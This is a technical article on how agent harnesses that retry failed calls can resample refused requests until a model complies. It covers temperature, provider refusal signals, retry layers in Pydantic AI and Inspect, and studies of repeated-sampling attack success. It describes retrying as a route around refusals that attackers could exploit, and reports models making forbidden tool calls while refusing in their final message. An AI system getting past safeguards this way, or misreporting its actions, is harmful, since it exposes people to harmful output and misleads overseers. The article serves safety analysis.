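# Retrying Refused Requests in AI Agents: How Repeated Sampling Turns Refusals into Compliance

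## Refusals, agents and retries

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, and most of these models refuse some requests. The software that runs an agent repeats calls to the model that fail. If it treats a refusal as a failure, it sends the request again, and the model may comply on a later try because its answers vary from one call to the next.

Suppose a landlord tells an office agent to draft a letter that looks like a court notice, to frighten a tenant into moving out. The model declines and offers to write an ordinary letter about the unpaid rent instead. The agent's software checks each answer for an addressee, a subject line and a body, because its engineer wanted to catch incomplete letters. The refusal has none of these, so the software treats it as a failure and sends the same request again. The model declines again in slightly different words. On the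 third call it writes the notice, complete with a case number and a deadline. This answer has all the required parts, so the software accepts it and shows the letter to the landlord. Neither the landlord nor the engineer learns that the model refused twice.

The harness is the program around the model that sends it requests and decides what happens next. The code that checked for a subject line is a validator. Each answer from the model counts as one attempt, so the landlord's request took three. The harness must therefore have had a retry budget (the maximum number of attempts after the first) of at least two.

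### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. This is why, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, a chatbot gives different answers when asked the same question several times.

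The conversion from scores to probabilities has a setting called temperature. With a score zᵢ for token i and a temperature T, the probability of drawing token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A worked example in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a model continuing "The dog chased" with only three candidates: "cat" with a score of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 and "car" with 0.1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Halve the temperature and "cat" rises to about 0.86. Double it and "cat" falls to about 0.50, with "ball" at 0.30 and "car" at 0.19. "Cat" stays the favourite throughout. What the temperature changes is how often the draw goes to something else.

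An answer to the landlord can open with an apology or with the heading of a court notice. As long as both openings have some probability, sampling can produce either one. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so a token sampled early can determine much of the rest of the answer.

Developers can make sampling less random. Some systems draw only from the likeliest tokens, which can rule out a rare opening altogether. Others set the temperature to zero. Because a literal zero would mean dividing by zero, most implementations instead pick the highest-scoring token or something close to it, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Answers from commercial services still vary at this setting. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes the intended randomness of sampling from an unintended kind, in which the scores themselves shift between identical requests, partly because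 successive requests are likely to run on different processors. In its two-week test of one commercial model, the probabilities returned for a single-letter prompt fluctuated around an average. Where two openings have nearly equal scores, such fluctuations could be enough to change which one the model picks, so a temperature of zero reduces the variation between attempts but doesn't guarantee that a refusal will repeat.

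### What the harness does

Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer who works on an agent, describes its central loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, its own standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool request or a message for the user. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message. One instruction may set off hundreds of tool calls, and each query samples a new response, which may be a refusal.

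In this plain form, the loop handles a refusal well enough. It treats the refusal as a message for the user and stops, and the landlord reads it. Problems arise when the harness has its own test of whether a task is finished. One such test is a validator. Another is a rule that the task ends only when the model calls a particular tool. *ReAct Agent*, documentation from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a default loop that responds to a model that has stopped calling tools with a message urging it to proceed. A refusal has no subject line and calls no tool, so it fails both tests and the harness treats it as unfinished work.

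The model also keeps no record of its earlier refusals. The harness that Bolin describes resends the conversation with each request and doesn't rely on any state stored at the other end, so anything the harness leaves out of the prompt cannot affect the next answer. In the landlord's case, the harness discarded each refusal before trying again, so all three attempts started from the same text.

The model and the agent can therefore differ in how readily they comply. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the general point that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. In the example, the model refused two of three attempts, but the agent complied with the one request it was given. A safety test that sends each request to the model once, without the harness, measures only the model's compliance.

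### How a refusal reaches the calling program

The simplest case is a refusal that the model writes as its answer. The call succeeds and the model finishes normally, so only the wording shows that the work was not done. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals by the model as standard text responses. To recognise one, the harness has to check the text's meaning, for instance by searching for typical phrases or passing the answer to a second model.

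Some interfaces make this easier. When a developer asks for output in a fixed form, OpenAI returns any refusal in a separate field, because a refusal may not fit that form. A harness that doesn't check this field detects only that the expected output is missing, much as it would if the answer had reached its length limit. For an older mode that guarantees less about the form, OpenAI suggests a validation library "and potentially retries", which is sound advice for formatting errors such as a missing bracket. The landlord's engineer built more or less the same thing.

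A classifier refusal occurs when a separate safety classifier examines the request, or the answer as it is generated, and stops the exchange. The model itself might have continued. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes such a refusal as a successful response with a marker that identifies it as a refusal. The content is either empty or a fragment that the caller should discard. A harness that checks only whether the call succeeded will miss the marker and treat this content as the answer. Anthropic warns that monitoring will also miss these refusals if it counts only errors.

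Other providers turn some of these decisions into errors. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that runs on both the prompt and the answer. If the filter blocks the prompt, the caller gets an error with status code 400, the web's general code for a bad request. If it blocks the answer, the caller usually gets a successful response that has no content but includes a note that the filter intervened.

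Once a refusal has become an error, calling code may handle it like any other error. LiteLLM, a software library that gives many providers' models a common interface, lists timeouts, rate limits and content policy violations together in its *Exception Mapping*. They have different names and codes, so code can tell them apart, but a common shortcut is to catch every error in a single branch and try again, which ignores the difference. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a related problem: even when a tester has asked for refusals to raise a distinct error, a harness that catches errors broadly can suppress it.

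A refusal can also be mistaken for inability. If a test doesn't mark refusals, a refused task typically scores zero, and UK AISI notes that evaluators then can't distinguish it from a failure to do the task. An evaluator measuring what a model can do therefore has a legitimate reason to retry refusals. In a product for landlords, the same code can lead the model to carry out a real user's request that it first refused.

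### A fault says nothing about the request

Retrying is much older than language models, and it works for its original purpose, which is handling temporary failures between programs on a network. Engineers call these transient faults. Microsoft's *Retry pattern* gives as examples a momentary loss of connection, a briefly unavailable service and a timeout when a service is busy. Rate limiting is another example, in which an overloaded service rejects requests until the load eases. Such faults usually clear up on their own, so the standard remedy is to wait a little, resend the request, wait longer if that fails and give up after a set number of tries.

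None of these faults depends on what the request asks for. The busy server would also have timed out if the landlord had asked for a birthday card. A refusal, however, is a judgment about the request itself. Asking for a birthday card instead of the court notice would avoid the refusal, but waiting an hour would not change the grounds for refusing the notice.

A refusal may be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in computer security and the life sciences can trigger its classifiers, and a decision that changes from one sample to the next is weak evidence that a request is either harmful or harmless. But overriding a refusal requires some reason to think it was wrong, and a harness that resamples and keeps only compliant responses doesn't provide one.

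Engineering guidance has long advised against retrying failures that are not transient. Microsoft recommends cancelling the operation in such cases, and considers the retry pattern a poor fit for errors in an application's own business logic. A companion Microsoft guide says there is no point in repeating an invalid operation, such as updating a database record that does not exist.

In conventional software, ignoring this advice does little harm. A record that is missing on the first call is still missing on the fifth, so the program only wastes a few seconds before reporting the failure. A sampled model, however, can refuse a request on the first attempt and comply on the third, so retrying a refusal as if it were a temporary error can change the outcome.

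How often a retry succeeds depends on the kind of refusal and on the request. Anthropic tells developers that a request blocked by its classifiers will usually be refused again if they resend it to the same model, and recommends switching to a different model. UK AISI observes that simply retrying sometimes works, perhaps because the request lies close to a filter's decision boundary. Both can be true if most refused requests lie well away from the boundary and a minority lie near it. The number of retries allowed matters a good deal for that minority.

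### Silent safety degradation

Silent safety degradation is a rise in a system's compliance with requests its model tends to refuse, with no change to the model and no visible record of the refusals. It is what happened to the landlord's agent, but across a whole system. Because the model is the same, anyone who reruns its safety tests one answer at a time will get the same reassuring result as before. The people who run the system see the completed job but not the two refusals before it. Showing those refusals on a dashboard would not have reduced the rise in compliance, but it would have let somebody notice the rise and decide whether to accept it.

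The definition covers both justified and mistaken refusals. A nurse who gets an answer to a harmless question about drug doses on the second attempt adds to the rise just as the landlord does. This makes the term a little unfair to some systems, but it lets researchers measure the rise by counting, without first deciding which refusals were justified.

Silent safety degradation differs from a jailbreak, in which someone deliberately tries to get past a model's safeguards. Microsoft describes attacks through the user's prompt as prompts designed to provoke behaviour that the model's training or instructions rule out, using methods that range from elaborate role-play to subtler subversion. The landlord wanted a nasty letter, but asked for it once, in plain words, and did nothing to overcome a refusal that never appeared on the screen. The engineer wanted letters with subject lines. Neither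 of them intended the crucial step of discarding the refusals and asking again.

An attacker may nevertheless use the same mechanism, repeating a request until the model complies. The chance of success is the same whether the repetition is malicious or comes from a default setting. A jailbreak detector searches the prompt for signs of manipulation, but in the landlord's case there are none. The cause is in the harness, probably in a few lines of code that nobody connected with safety, so a defender should look there instead.

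Some cases fall in between. A developer may deliberately turn on retries for refusals and log each refusal. Others can inspect that decision, so it isn't silent. Or a user may notice that one company's agent seldom refuses for long and start sending it requests that other agents refuse. The user intends the result, as in a jailbreak, but the company doesn't know that its harness is causing it by retrying refused requests.

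## The same request can be refused once and answered the next time

The landlord's agent got its court notice on the third attempt. How likely that is in a real system depends on the per-attempt compliance probability, p, which is the chance that the model complies with a given request on any one attempt. If a model would refuse the court notice 95 times in 100, p is 0.05. When p is zero, retrying only wastes money, and when p is one, there are no refusals to retry. Retries change the outcome only for requests in between, so it matters which requests those are and how many there are.

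A single refusal is weak evidence about p, the chance that the model complies, because any p below one can produce a refusal. Estimating p requires sending the same request many times and counting how often the model complies. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, borrows this approach from the stress tests that engineers run on components, and treats each answer as a trial with a fixed chance of failure. Changing the request, model, standing instructions, tools, earlier messages or sampling settings can change p.

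Three requests are useful for testing the idea. A request for bomb-making instructions is plainly harmful. A request for a long passage from a copyrighted book is borderline, since copyright limits what a model may reproduce but the harm is slight. A request for Sherlock Holmes's medical records looks like a breach of medical privacy but is harmless, because Holmes is fictional. Ideally, p, the probability that the model complies, would be near zero for the bomb request and near one for the Holmes request.

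### How many decisions change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A seed is the number that starts the random draw, so changing it can change the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku then sorted all 70,080 answers into refusals, full compliance, and partial answers hedged with warnings.

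For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all fall into the same category. Gemma 3 12B was the most consistent and Qwen 3 8B the least. These figures probably overstate how many requests a retry would convert, because a change from refusal to a partial answer counts as much as a change to full compliance, and the 20 answers span four temperatures, whereas a plain retry uses only one. Larsen also reports that Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed category for 9.5% of prompts when the temperature stayed at 0 and for 19.6% when it stayed at 1.

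However, Llama's rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1, so more variation did not mean more compliance. Larsen suspects that many answers at that setting were too incoherent to engage with the request.

Prompts with blatant words such as "bomb" or "kill" got more consistent responses, though the correlation was weak (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The least stable prompts were mostly about copyright. In 20 tries, one request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three complete ones. But requests for harmful instructions can be unstable too. One drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight complete ones.

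Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt. One answer matched the most common label among all 20 in 92.4% of cases, compared with 95.0% for three answers and 97.8% for ten. This is sensible advice for finding out what a model usually does, but not for assessing a system that retries refusals, because such a system needs only one compliant answer, however unusual. For the copyrighted passage, three of the 20 answers were complete. If the true probability of a complete answer is 0.15, three samples would contain none about 61% of the time. A harness that allowed three retries after the first attempt, and stopped only when it got the full passage, would still get it nearly half the time.

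### Starting from a refusal

A harness retries only after a refusal, so tests that start with refused requests match its situation more closely. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on seven open models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They had each model answer 2,650 prompts by always picking the most likely token, and kept the prompts it refused. They then randomly sampled ten answers to each of those prompts.

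At a temperature of 1, between 3% and 17% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate and Qwen 2.5 7B the highest, with the much newer Qwen3.8-27B at 14%. At a temperature of 2, the range was 15% to 38%. Howard and colleagues threw out garbled text before counting, so their result suggests that higher temperatures do weaken refusals and that the drop in Larsen's compliance figures came from incoherence.

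Llama 3.1 8B looks far steadier here than in Larsen's experiment, where its decisions changed on 27% of prompts, partly because partial answers no longer count as a separate category. The sampling method also differs. Larsen let the model draw from its whole vocabulary, while Howard and colleagues excluded unlikely tokens. Two products that use the same model can therefore have a different p for the same request.

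Some of the refusals that later became answers were mistakes in the first place. Just over half of the 2,650 prompts were harmless, including some worded to look dangerous, and the models refused a number of these harmless prompts. Howard and colleagues do not separate harmful from harmless prompts in the ten-answer results, so the 3% to 17% figures don't show how often a later attempt produced something harmful and how often it corrected a mistaken refusal.

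A simple classifier that read a model's internal state just before the first word of the answer could predict almost perfectly whether the most likely answer would be a refusal. The request therefore largely sets the odds of refusal before sampling begins. Sampling then determines whether the model actually gives the more likely kind of answer, and the answer can diverge from it very early. Of 91 refusals that Qwen 2.5 wrote to one set of harmful prompts, 87 began with the same four words of apology. At a temperature of 2, 43% of its sampled answers to refused prompts departed from the usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began like any known refusal.

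When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, both the reasoning and the answer can vary by chance. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports how widely answers to the same prompt vary when scored by how much they help with a forbidden request. In all four reasoning models, the scores varied less when the researchers held the reasoning fixed and resampled only the answer. In one model, the spread fell from 0.212 to 0.108. A retry that generates new reasoning should therefore turn a refusal into compliance more often than one that keeps the old reasoning.

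### A hundred answers to each request

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) made many more attempts in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 plainly harmful requests from a standard test set, including one for bomb instructions, to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, with identical wording. They set the temperature to 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models, because they wanted an everyday setting rather than one raised to provoke failures.

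When the model answered each request once, every judge counted zero successes in 50. With 100 answers per request, the result depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | What counts as a success | Requests with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | The answer contains no stock refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | The answer's risk score is above 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, a language model | The answer doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing enough | 50% |
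| Informal manual review | The reviewer's own judgment | About 42% |

These are attack success rates at 100 attempts (ASR@100), the share of harmful test requests for which the judge rates at least one of 100 attempts successful.

The 100% figure is the least informative because a keyword search passes any text without an apology, and some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. The two lowest figures deserve more weight, partly because the manual review and Qwen3 largely agreed on the cases that Qwen3 had passed. Even 42% is high, given that the model refused all of these requests when each was asked once.

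That result is still compatible with a very low p. A request with at least one success in 100 may have succeeded once or fifty times, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that their result doesn't estimate the chance per answer. The earlier zero out of 50 doesn't pin down p either, since an average p of up to about 6% could plausibly produce it. At a p of 1%, a harness like the landlord's, with a retry budget of two, would get a harmful answer about 3% of the time. That is a small chance for one request, but it would produce about 30,000 harmful answers over a million such requests.

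Nguyen and colleagues caution that Llama 2 is an old, small model and that they tested only 50 requests. They ran the experiment once, so they cannot say how much the percentages would change on a second run, and they claim no statistical significance. They also leave open whether the extra successes reveal a tendency to comply that training had only made rare, or are by-products of sampling that the judge wrongly counted as successes. The manual review points towards the first explanation but is too informal to establish it.

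### More answers, more chances for the judge to be wrong

The second explanation needs taking seriously because a hundred answers give the judge a hundred chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues work through a hypothetical case. Imagine a judge that mistakes 1% of unsuccessful answers for successes, with each mistake independent of the others. If a model gives 50 answers to each request and never once complies, the chance that the judge reports at least one success for a request is

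1 − (1 − 0.01)^50 ≈ 0.395

so the judge would report an attack success rate of about 40% for a model that refused everything. Over 100 answers the same judge would reach 63%. To arrive at 50%, the figure from Qwen3, it would need an error rate of only 0.7%. A judge that is 99% accurate would be excellent for scoring single answers and close to useless here. Taking the best of many answers actively selects the ones that fool it.

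Qwen3's real mistakes probably cluster on certain requests and styles of answer, which would make the inflation smaller than this. But nobody has independently measured its error rate in this setting, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

Misread refusals are also a concern, though a smaller one, in the experiment by Howard and colleagues, which sampled ten answers per prompt. An error rate of 1% could add almost ten percentage points to their results. They labelled each answer by majority vote of a panel of three models and checked 50 of the labels against three people. The panel agreed on all 20 answers that most of the people called refusals, but 20 cases can't rule out an error rate of several per cent. The Llama result is stronger evidence of a low error rate, because only 3% of prompts showed even one apparent non-refusal in ten answers. The panel is therefore unlikely to have misread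 more than about 0.3% of Llama's refusals, though its error rate could be higher for other models.

When the panel and the people disagreed, the panel was stricter. One of the five disputed answers declined to provide the medical records of Sherlock Holmes. The panel called this a refusal, but most of the people didn't. Under their guidelines, saying that a request is impossible counted as an answer, which seems right here because Holmes is fictional. So even for a harmless request, p depends on what counts as compliance, and a harness that searches for "I can't" will count differently from a human reader.

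### When the server changes the answer

Batching is one reason token scores can shift between identical requests even at a temperature of zero. A server usually processes several requests together to use its hardware efficiently, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds and rounds numbers. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often this changes whether a model refuses.

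The first experiment used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Automated scoring found that the label changed in 0.51% of safety comparisons, compared with 0.14% for ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Kadadekar then read 63 of the suspect cases and judged only 17 to be real changes. The others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer misclassified. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though it relies on one reviewer's judgment.

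An extension to 15 models found rates from zero to 2.39%, without this kind of hand correction. The models whose answers in general changed most under batching also had the most changes in refusals, so a developer can treat frequent answer changes as a warning that refusals may change too.

Kadadekar also tested directly whether batching caused the changes. On 55 suspect prompts, standard serving software reproduced 22 changes. With an existing setting that makes the calculation independent of batch size, there were none. Batching therefore caused the changes for this software and these small models.

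In the 15-model test, batching turned 159 compliant answers into refusals and 81 refusals into compliant answers. Someone who tests models one answer at a time would call that a slight gain in safety. But a harness that retries refusals sends only the refusals back for another try and accepts compliant answers as they are. Random variation can therefore raise the system's compliance even when it favours refusal on balance.

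Larsen's 9.5% at a temperature of zero is much higher than these rates. Some of the gap may come from differences in prompts and models, and from Larsen counting shifts between refusal and partial compliance, but an automated judge also scored every answer. Given what happened to Kadadekar's figures, the 9.5% probably overestimates how often a refusal turns into real help. At a temperature of zero, retrying most refused requests will just produce another refusal.

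### Whether p in chat holds for agents

Everything so far concerns a model that answers in text. An agent also has tools, long standing instructions, and often a history of earlier steps. Average compliance seems to differ between chat and tool use, but the available studies mostly compare one answer from each, so they don't measure p for each request.

The cleanest comparison is in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on the same harmful requests with and without tools. Each request combined text with an image, and the tools' functions included zooming in and reading text in the image. With tools, the rate of failing to refuse rose for every model, by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. A fake zoom tool that returned the original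 image gave almost the same failure rate as a real one, so the information from the tools was probably not the main cause of the increase.

Takehi and colleagues think the original request has less effect on the model when a lot of tool output follows it. Repeating the request just before the final answer made refusals more common in every model they tested, which supports this explanation. They also found more failures after more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because the model controls how many calls it makes, and one already on course to answer will naturally make more.

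Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a much larger gap in five open models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a plain chat version and a version that named tools the model could call. They used code to check the model's calls for forbidden actions, such as fetching protected records.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
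|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The last two columns are close, so knowing that Qwen had refused a request in chat barely helped predict whether it would make the forbidden call. If refusals in chat carried over to tool use, the last column would be near zero. However, the wording changed along with the tools, so the table doesn't compare p for the same request in two settings. Each version also got only one answer, so some of the difference between chat and tool use could be ordinary variation between samples. A low rate of unsafe calls doesn't necessarily reflect good judgment either. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

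Standing instructions can matter more than tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models from early 2026, mostly on requests that used jailbreak techniques. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 73% of runs when instructed to be cautious and in 16% when instructed to use its tools freely. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 95% and 74%. Many developers tell an agent to use its tools freely to make it more diligent, and would not think of that instruction as a safety setting.

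The paper's main finding is that all six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then declined the request in their final message. When instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals and 7% of Claude's came after such a call. A harness that checks only the final message would count these runs as refusals and might retry them, repeating an action the model had already taken. For an agent, p therefore has to cover the model's actions as well as its written replies.

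Two further studies suggest that no simple correction will convert a refusal rate measured in chat into one for an agent. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set of harmful prompts on its own, but 85% when it could search Wikipedia. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), however, reports that refusal rates shift unpredictably as an agent's context grows, and that some models refuse much more after a certain length. Anyone who wants to know p for a request that arises at step 40 of a task has to measure it at that step, inside the harness.

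### Current frontier models

As of late 2026, few published tests appear to send an unchanged request many times to the leading commercial models. The repeated-sampling figures above come from open models, most of them small, and Qwen3.8-27B is the closest of these to the frontier. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each case three times on commercial models, but they pool the runs and don't report how often the three runs gave different results.

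Existing refusal rates based on one answer per request don't show how much retrying matters. Takehi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 with tools failed to refuse about a quarter of harmful requests. If it always answers the same quarter and never the rest, retrying would change nothing. If it answers every request a quarter of the time, allowing nine retries would get about 95% of them answered. The model's actual behavior is presumably somewhere in between, and sampling ten answers to each request would show roughly where.

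## Which retry mechanisms ask again after a refusal

Whether an agent program asks a model again after a refusal depends on its code, and most programs contain several separate pieces of retry code. Pydantic AI, an open-source Python framework for building agents, documents its own in unusual detail. Pydantic's *Retries* lists eight layers at which a program can repeat a failed step, each with its own settings and limits. Pydantic also describes what triggers each layer, so a reader can work out whether a refusal would trigger it.

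| Layer | What triggers a retry | Can a refusal trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | A network fault, or an error status the developer chose to retry | Only if the provider reports the refusal as an error |
| Provider SDK | A rate limit, server error or dropped connection | Rarely, and only if it arrives as an error |
| Durable execution | A model request that ends in an error | Only if it arrives as an error |
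| Model fallback | A provider error, or a condition the developer adds | Yes, if the developer adds refusals |
| Model request attempts | A developer's code asks for another attempt | Yes, if that code looks for refusals |
| Tool | Invalid arguments, a timeout, an invented tool name, or a complaint from the tool | Indirectly, if the tool contains another agent that refuses |
| Output | A final answer that fails validation, or a response with nothing usable in it | Yes, often without anyone intending it |
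| Request hooks | A developer's code sends the answer back with a message | Yes, if that code objects to refusals |

The layers near the top of the table handle delivery and usually classify a refusal as a success. The risk of retrying a refusal is mostly in the lower layers, where code examines what the model wrote.

### Layers that resend after an error

The transport, the code that sends a request over the network, retries nothing unless the developer installs a version that does. The provider's SDK (software development kit) is its client library for calling its models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's SDKs both try each request up to three times by default. Durable execution runs the agent under a workflow engine, which records each step of a long job so that the job can survive a crash. Temporal, one such engine, repeats a failed model request without limit by default, unless the error is one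 that another try can't fix, such as a rejected access key.

These three layers respond to the same transient faults, and they don't treat a written refusal or a refusal from Anthropic's classifiers as one of those faults. Even in a batch, where Pydantic AI can resubmit items that failed on the provider's side, a refused item doesn't qualify because Anthropic marks it as having succeeded.

The exception is a provider that reports refusals as errors, as Microsoft's filter does when it blocks a prompt. If a developer sets the transport to retry every error status, it will resend the blocked prompt. One of Pydantic's code samples, meant for rate limits, would do this because it treats any status in the 400s or 500s as a failure. It allows ten attempts. Another sample retries only four statuses typical of a busy or broken server, so it would not resend a blocked prompt. The two samples differ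 by about a line of code, and a developer could easily copy the wrong one.

The Anthropic and Groq client libraries can also turn ten attempts into thirty, because by default they retry twice whenever the transport gives up and raises an error. This would affect refusals if, for example, a company put its own filter in front of the model and reported each block as an error.

However, resending a blocked prompt may not achieve much, because the filter examines the same text every time and its decision changes only if its score varies. A filter on the model's answer is easier to get past by repetition, because the model writes a new answer on each attempt. But Microsoft usually reports a blocked answer as a success, which these layers don't retry. So with Microsoft's filter, the blocks these layers can retry are mostly blocks on prompts, which repetition is probably less likely to get past.

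### Refusals that fail a check on the output

The landlord's court notice came from an output retry. In Pydantic AI, the developer declares the kind of final answer the agent should produce. Pydantic's *Output* explains that if plain text is allowed, any plain text from the model counts as the final answer. A written refusal then ends the run, and the user reads it. If the developer requires structured data instead, such as a record with fixed fields, a refusal in prose doesn't qualify, and the framework asks the model again.

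By default, Pydantic asks once more, so the model gets two attempts. It counts unusable responses, including prose refusals, against a single limit for the whole run. A structured answer with mistakes counts against a separate limit for the form the model was filling in. A prose refusal at one step therefore leaves fewer retries for later steps, which slightly limits repeated asking.

Pydantic's *Overview* justifies asking the same model again on the grounds that validation errors "stem from the non-deterministic nature of LLMs and may succeed on retry". This reasoning is sound for a missing field, but a validator that checks only an answer's format can't distinguish a missing field from a refusal.

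Even when an agent allows plain text, a validator added by the developer can make it retry a refusal. One of Pydantic's examples asks for a long story about a cat and sends back any answer shorter than 50 characters. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* uses "I cannot help with that." as a sample refusal. That is 24 characters long, so the validator would reject it and ask again. A longer refusal, with an explanation and an offer to help in some other way, would pass. Whether this agent retries a refusal would therefore depend on how much the model writes when it refuses.

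The sample refusal also shows how a classifier refusal can reach a validator. When a provider's filter stops a response but returns some text, Pydantic AI treats that text as ordinary output by default. Only an empty filtered response raises an error. Developers can enable an option that raises an error for every filtered response and attaches any partial text for inspection. This keeps the refusal away from validators that would handle it incorrectly. But other code must then handle the error, and if that code restarts the agent, the request is still retried.

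A better remedy is to give the model a valid way to decline. In Pydantic's example of an agent that writes database queries, the model can return either a query or a record called InvalidRequest that contains an error message. The validator tests each query against the database and sends faulty ones back, but it accepts an InvalidRequest. The landlord's engineer could have added a similar record for declined letters. The model might still sometimes refuse in prose, so the engineer would need to test it, but most refusals would no longer look like incomplete letters.

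The benefit disappears if another part of the program treats the declined record as a failure. In another Pydantic example, a router agent hands database questions to a specialist agent, which can return a failure record with an explanation. The hand-off code then sends the router a message that the specialist failed, with a request to try again. The record is meant for queries that can't work, but a refusal would also fit in it, and the router would then receive a deliberate refusal as an error. The router may give up by returning its own failure record, or it may reword the question and send it back. A tool that contains an agent can produce the same result through the tool layer.

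### Code that looks for refusals

Developers can also retry refusals on purpose with a hook, which is their own code that the framework runs at a set point, such as after each model response. The example in Pydantic's *Hooks* searches each response for the word "PLACEHOLDER" and, if it finds it, asks the model for real data. If a developer replaced that word with a common apology, the hook would retry refusals.

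Such a hook can ask again in two ways. It can send the answer back with a message. The refusal then stays in the conversation, where the model reads it, and the retry uses part of the output budget. The message itself may change the odds of compliance. The hook can also discard the response and repeat the request unchanged, which Pydantic AI calls a model request attempt. As in the landlord's case, the model gets no sign that it has already refused. These attempts don't use any retry budget, but the framework limits them to 100 per agent step.

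A hundred is a very high limit for repeated refusals. The framework's main guard against runaway agents, a limit of 50 model requests per run, doesn't stop these retries because it counts only responses that the agent accepted. Limits on tokens and cost do count rejected responses, so setting one gives a developer some protection, but refusals are short and cheap, so many can fit under the limit.

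Developers may not need to write a hook. Pydantic lets them specify the conditions for switching an agent to a different model, and a content-filter refusal can be one of them. A ready-made component for retrying the same model accepts the same type of condition, so a developer could apparently make an agent retry classifier refusals by naming a single error.

### How many of 18 requests a refusal can cause

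Retries at different layers multiply, because each retry at an outer layer sets off a new round of attempts in the layers beneath it. Pydantic gives the largest number of network requests for one task as

N × F × M × K

where N is the number of requests the agent makes to the model, F is the number of attempts at each of those through fallback or hooks, M is the number of tries the provider's SDK makes for each attempt, and K is the number of times the transport sends each try.

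In Pydantic's example, the agent has one model and no fallback, and it can ask for its final answer three times. Each time, the SDK makes up to three tries, and the transport sends each try up to twice. That allows 3 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests, or 36 with a fallback model. If each request can take ten seconds, 18 requests could keep the user waiting three minutes, plus any pauses between retries.

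A model that tends to refuse gets three chances to comply, even though the program can send up to 18 requests. The agent asks for a new final answer only after it has received one and found it invalid. The total reaches 18 only if the network fails five times before each answer, which adds 15 failed requests to the three that are answered. If the network works perfectly and the model refuses every time, the program sends only three requests, one because of the user's instruction and two because of the refusals.

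When a blocked prompt comes back as an error, there is no answer to validate, so the output layer never resends the prompt. If both the SDK and the transport were set to retry that error, they would send the prompt six times. With more common settings, they would send it once.

The product is therefore useful for estimating cost and delay, but it is a poor guide to how many times an agent can ask again after a refusal. Anyone checking a harness for this problem should count only the layers that a refusal can trigger. In Pydantic's example, this gives a retry budget of two, the same as the landlord's, and turning off the SDK's retries would not reduce it. Pydantic recommends letting only one of the delivery layers handle retries, which is good engineering advice, but an agent that follows it can still ask again after every refusal.

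### Inspect retries refusals on purpose

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, has an agent option called retry_refusals. The institute offers it for refusals that a plain retry can clear, such as those near a filter's decision boundary. Without it, one borderline refusal could end a long hacking exercise partway through and hide the model's skill.

Whether refusals are retried by default depends on which agent the evaluator picks. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the basic agent, react, doesn't retry refusals unless the evaluator turns retries on. The more elaborate deepagent, which adds planning, memory and the ability to delegate work to subagents, retries a refusal up to three times by default and passes the setting on to its subagents. Inspect can also run agents built with other software, but it doesn't retry their refusals by default.

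An evaluator who switches from react to deepagent for better planning also changes how the test handles refusals. This probably helps if the test measures capability. If it measures whether the model refuses harmful tasks, a react result reflects the first attempt at each step, while a deepagent result reflects up to four attempts, so two teams using different agents could correctly report different refusal rates for the same model.

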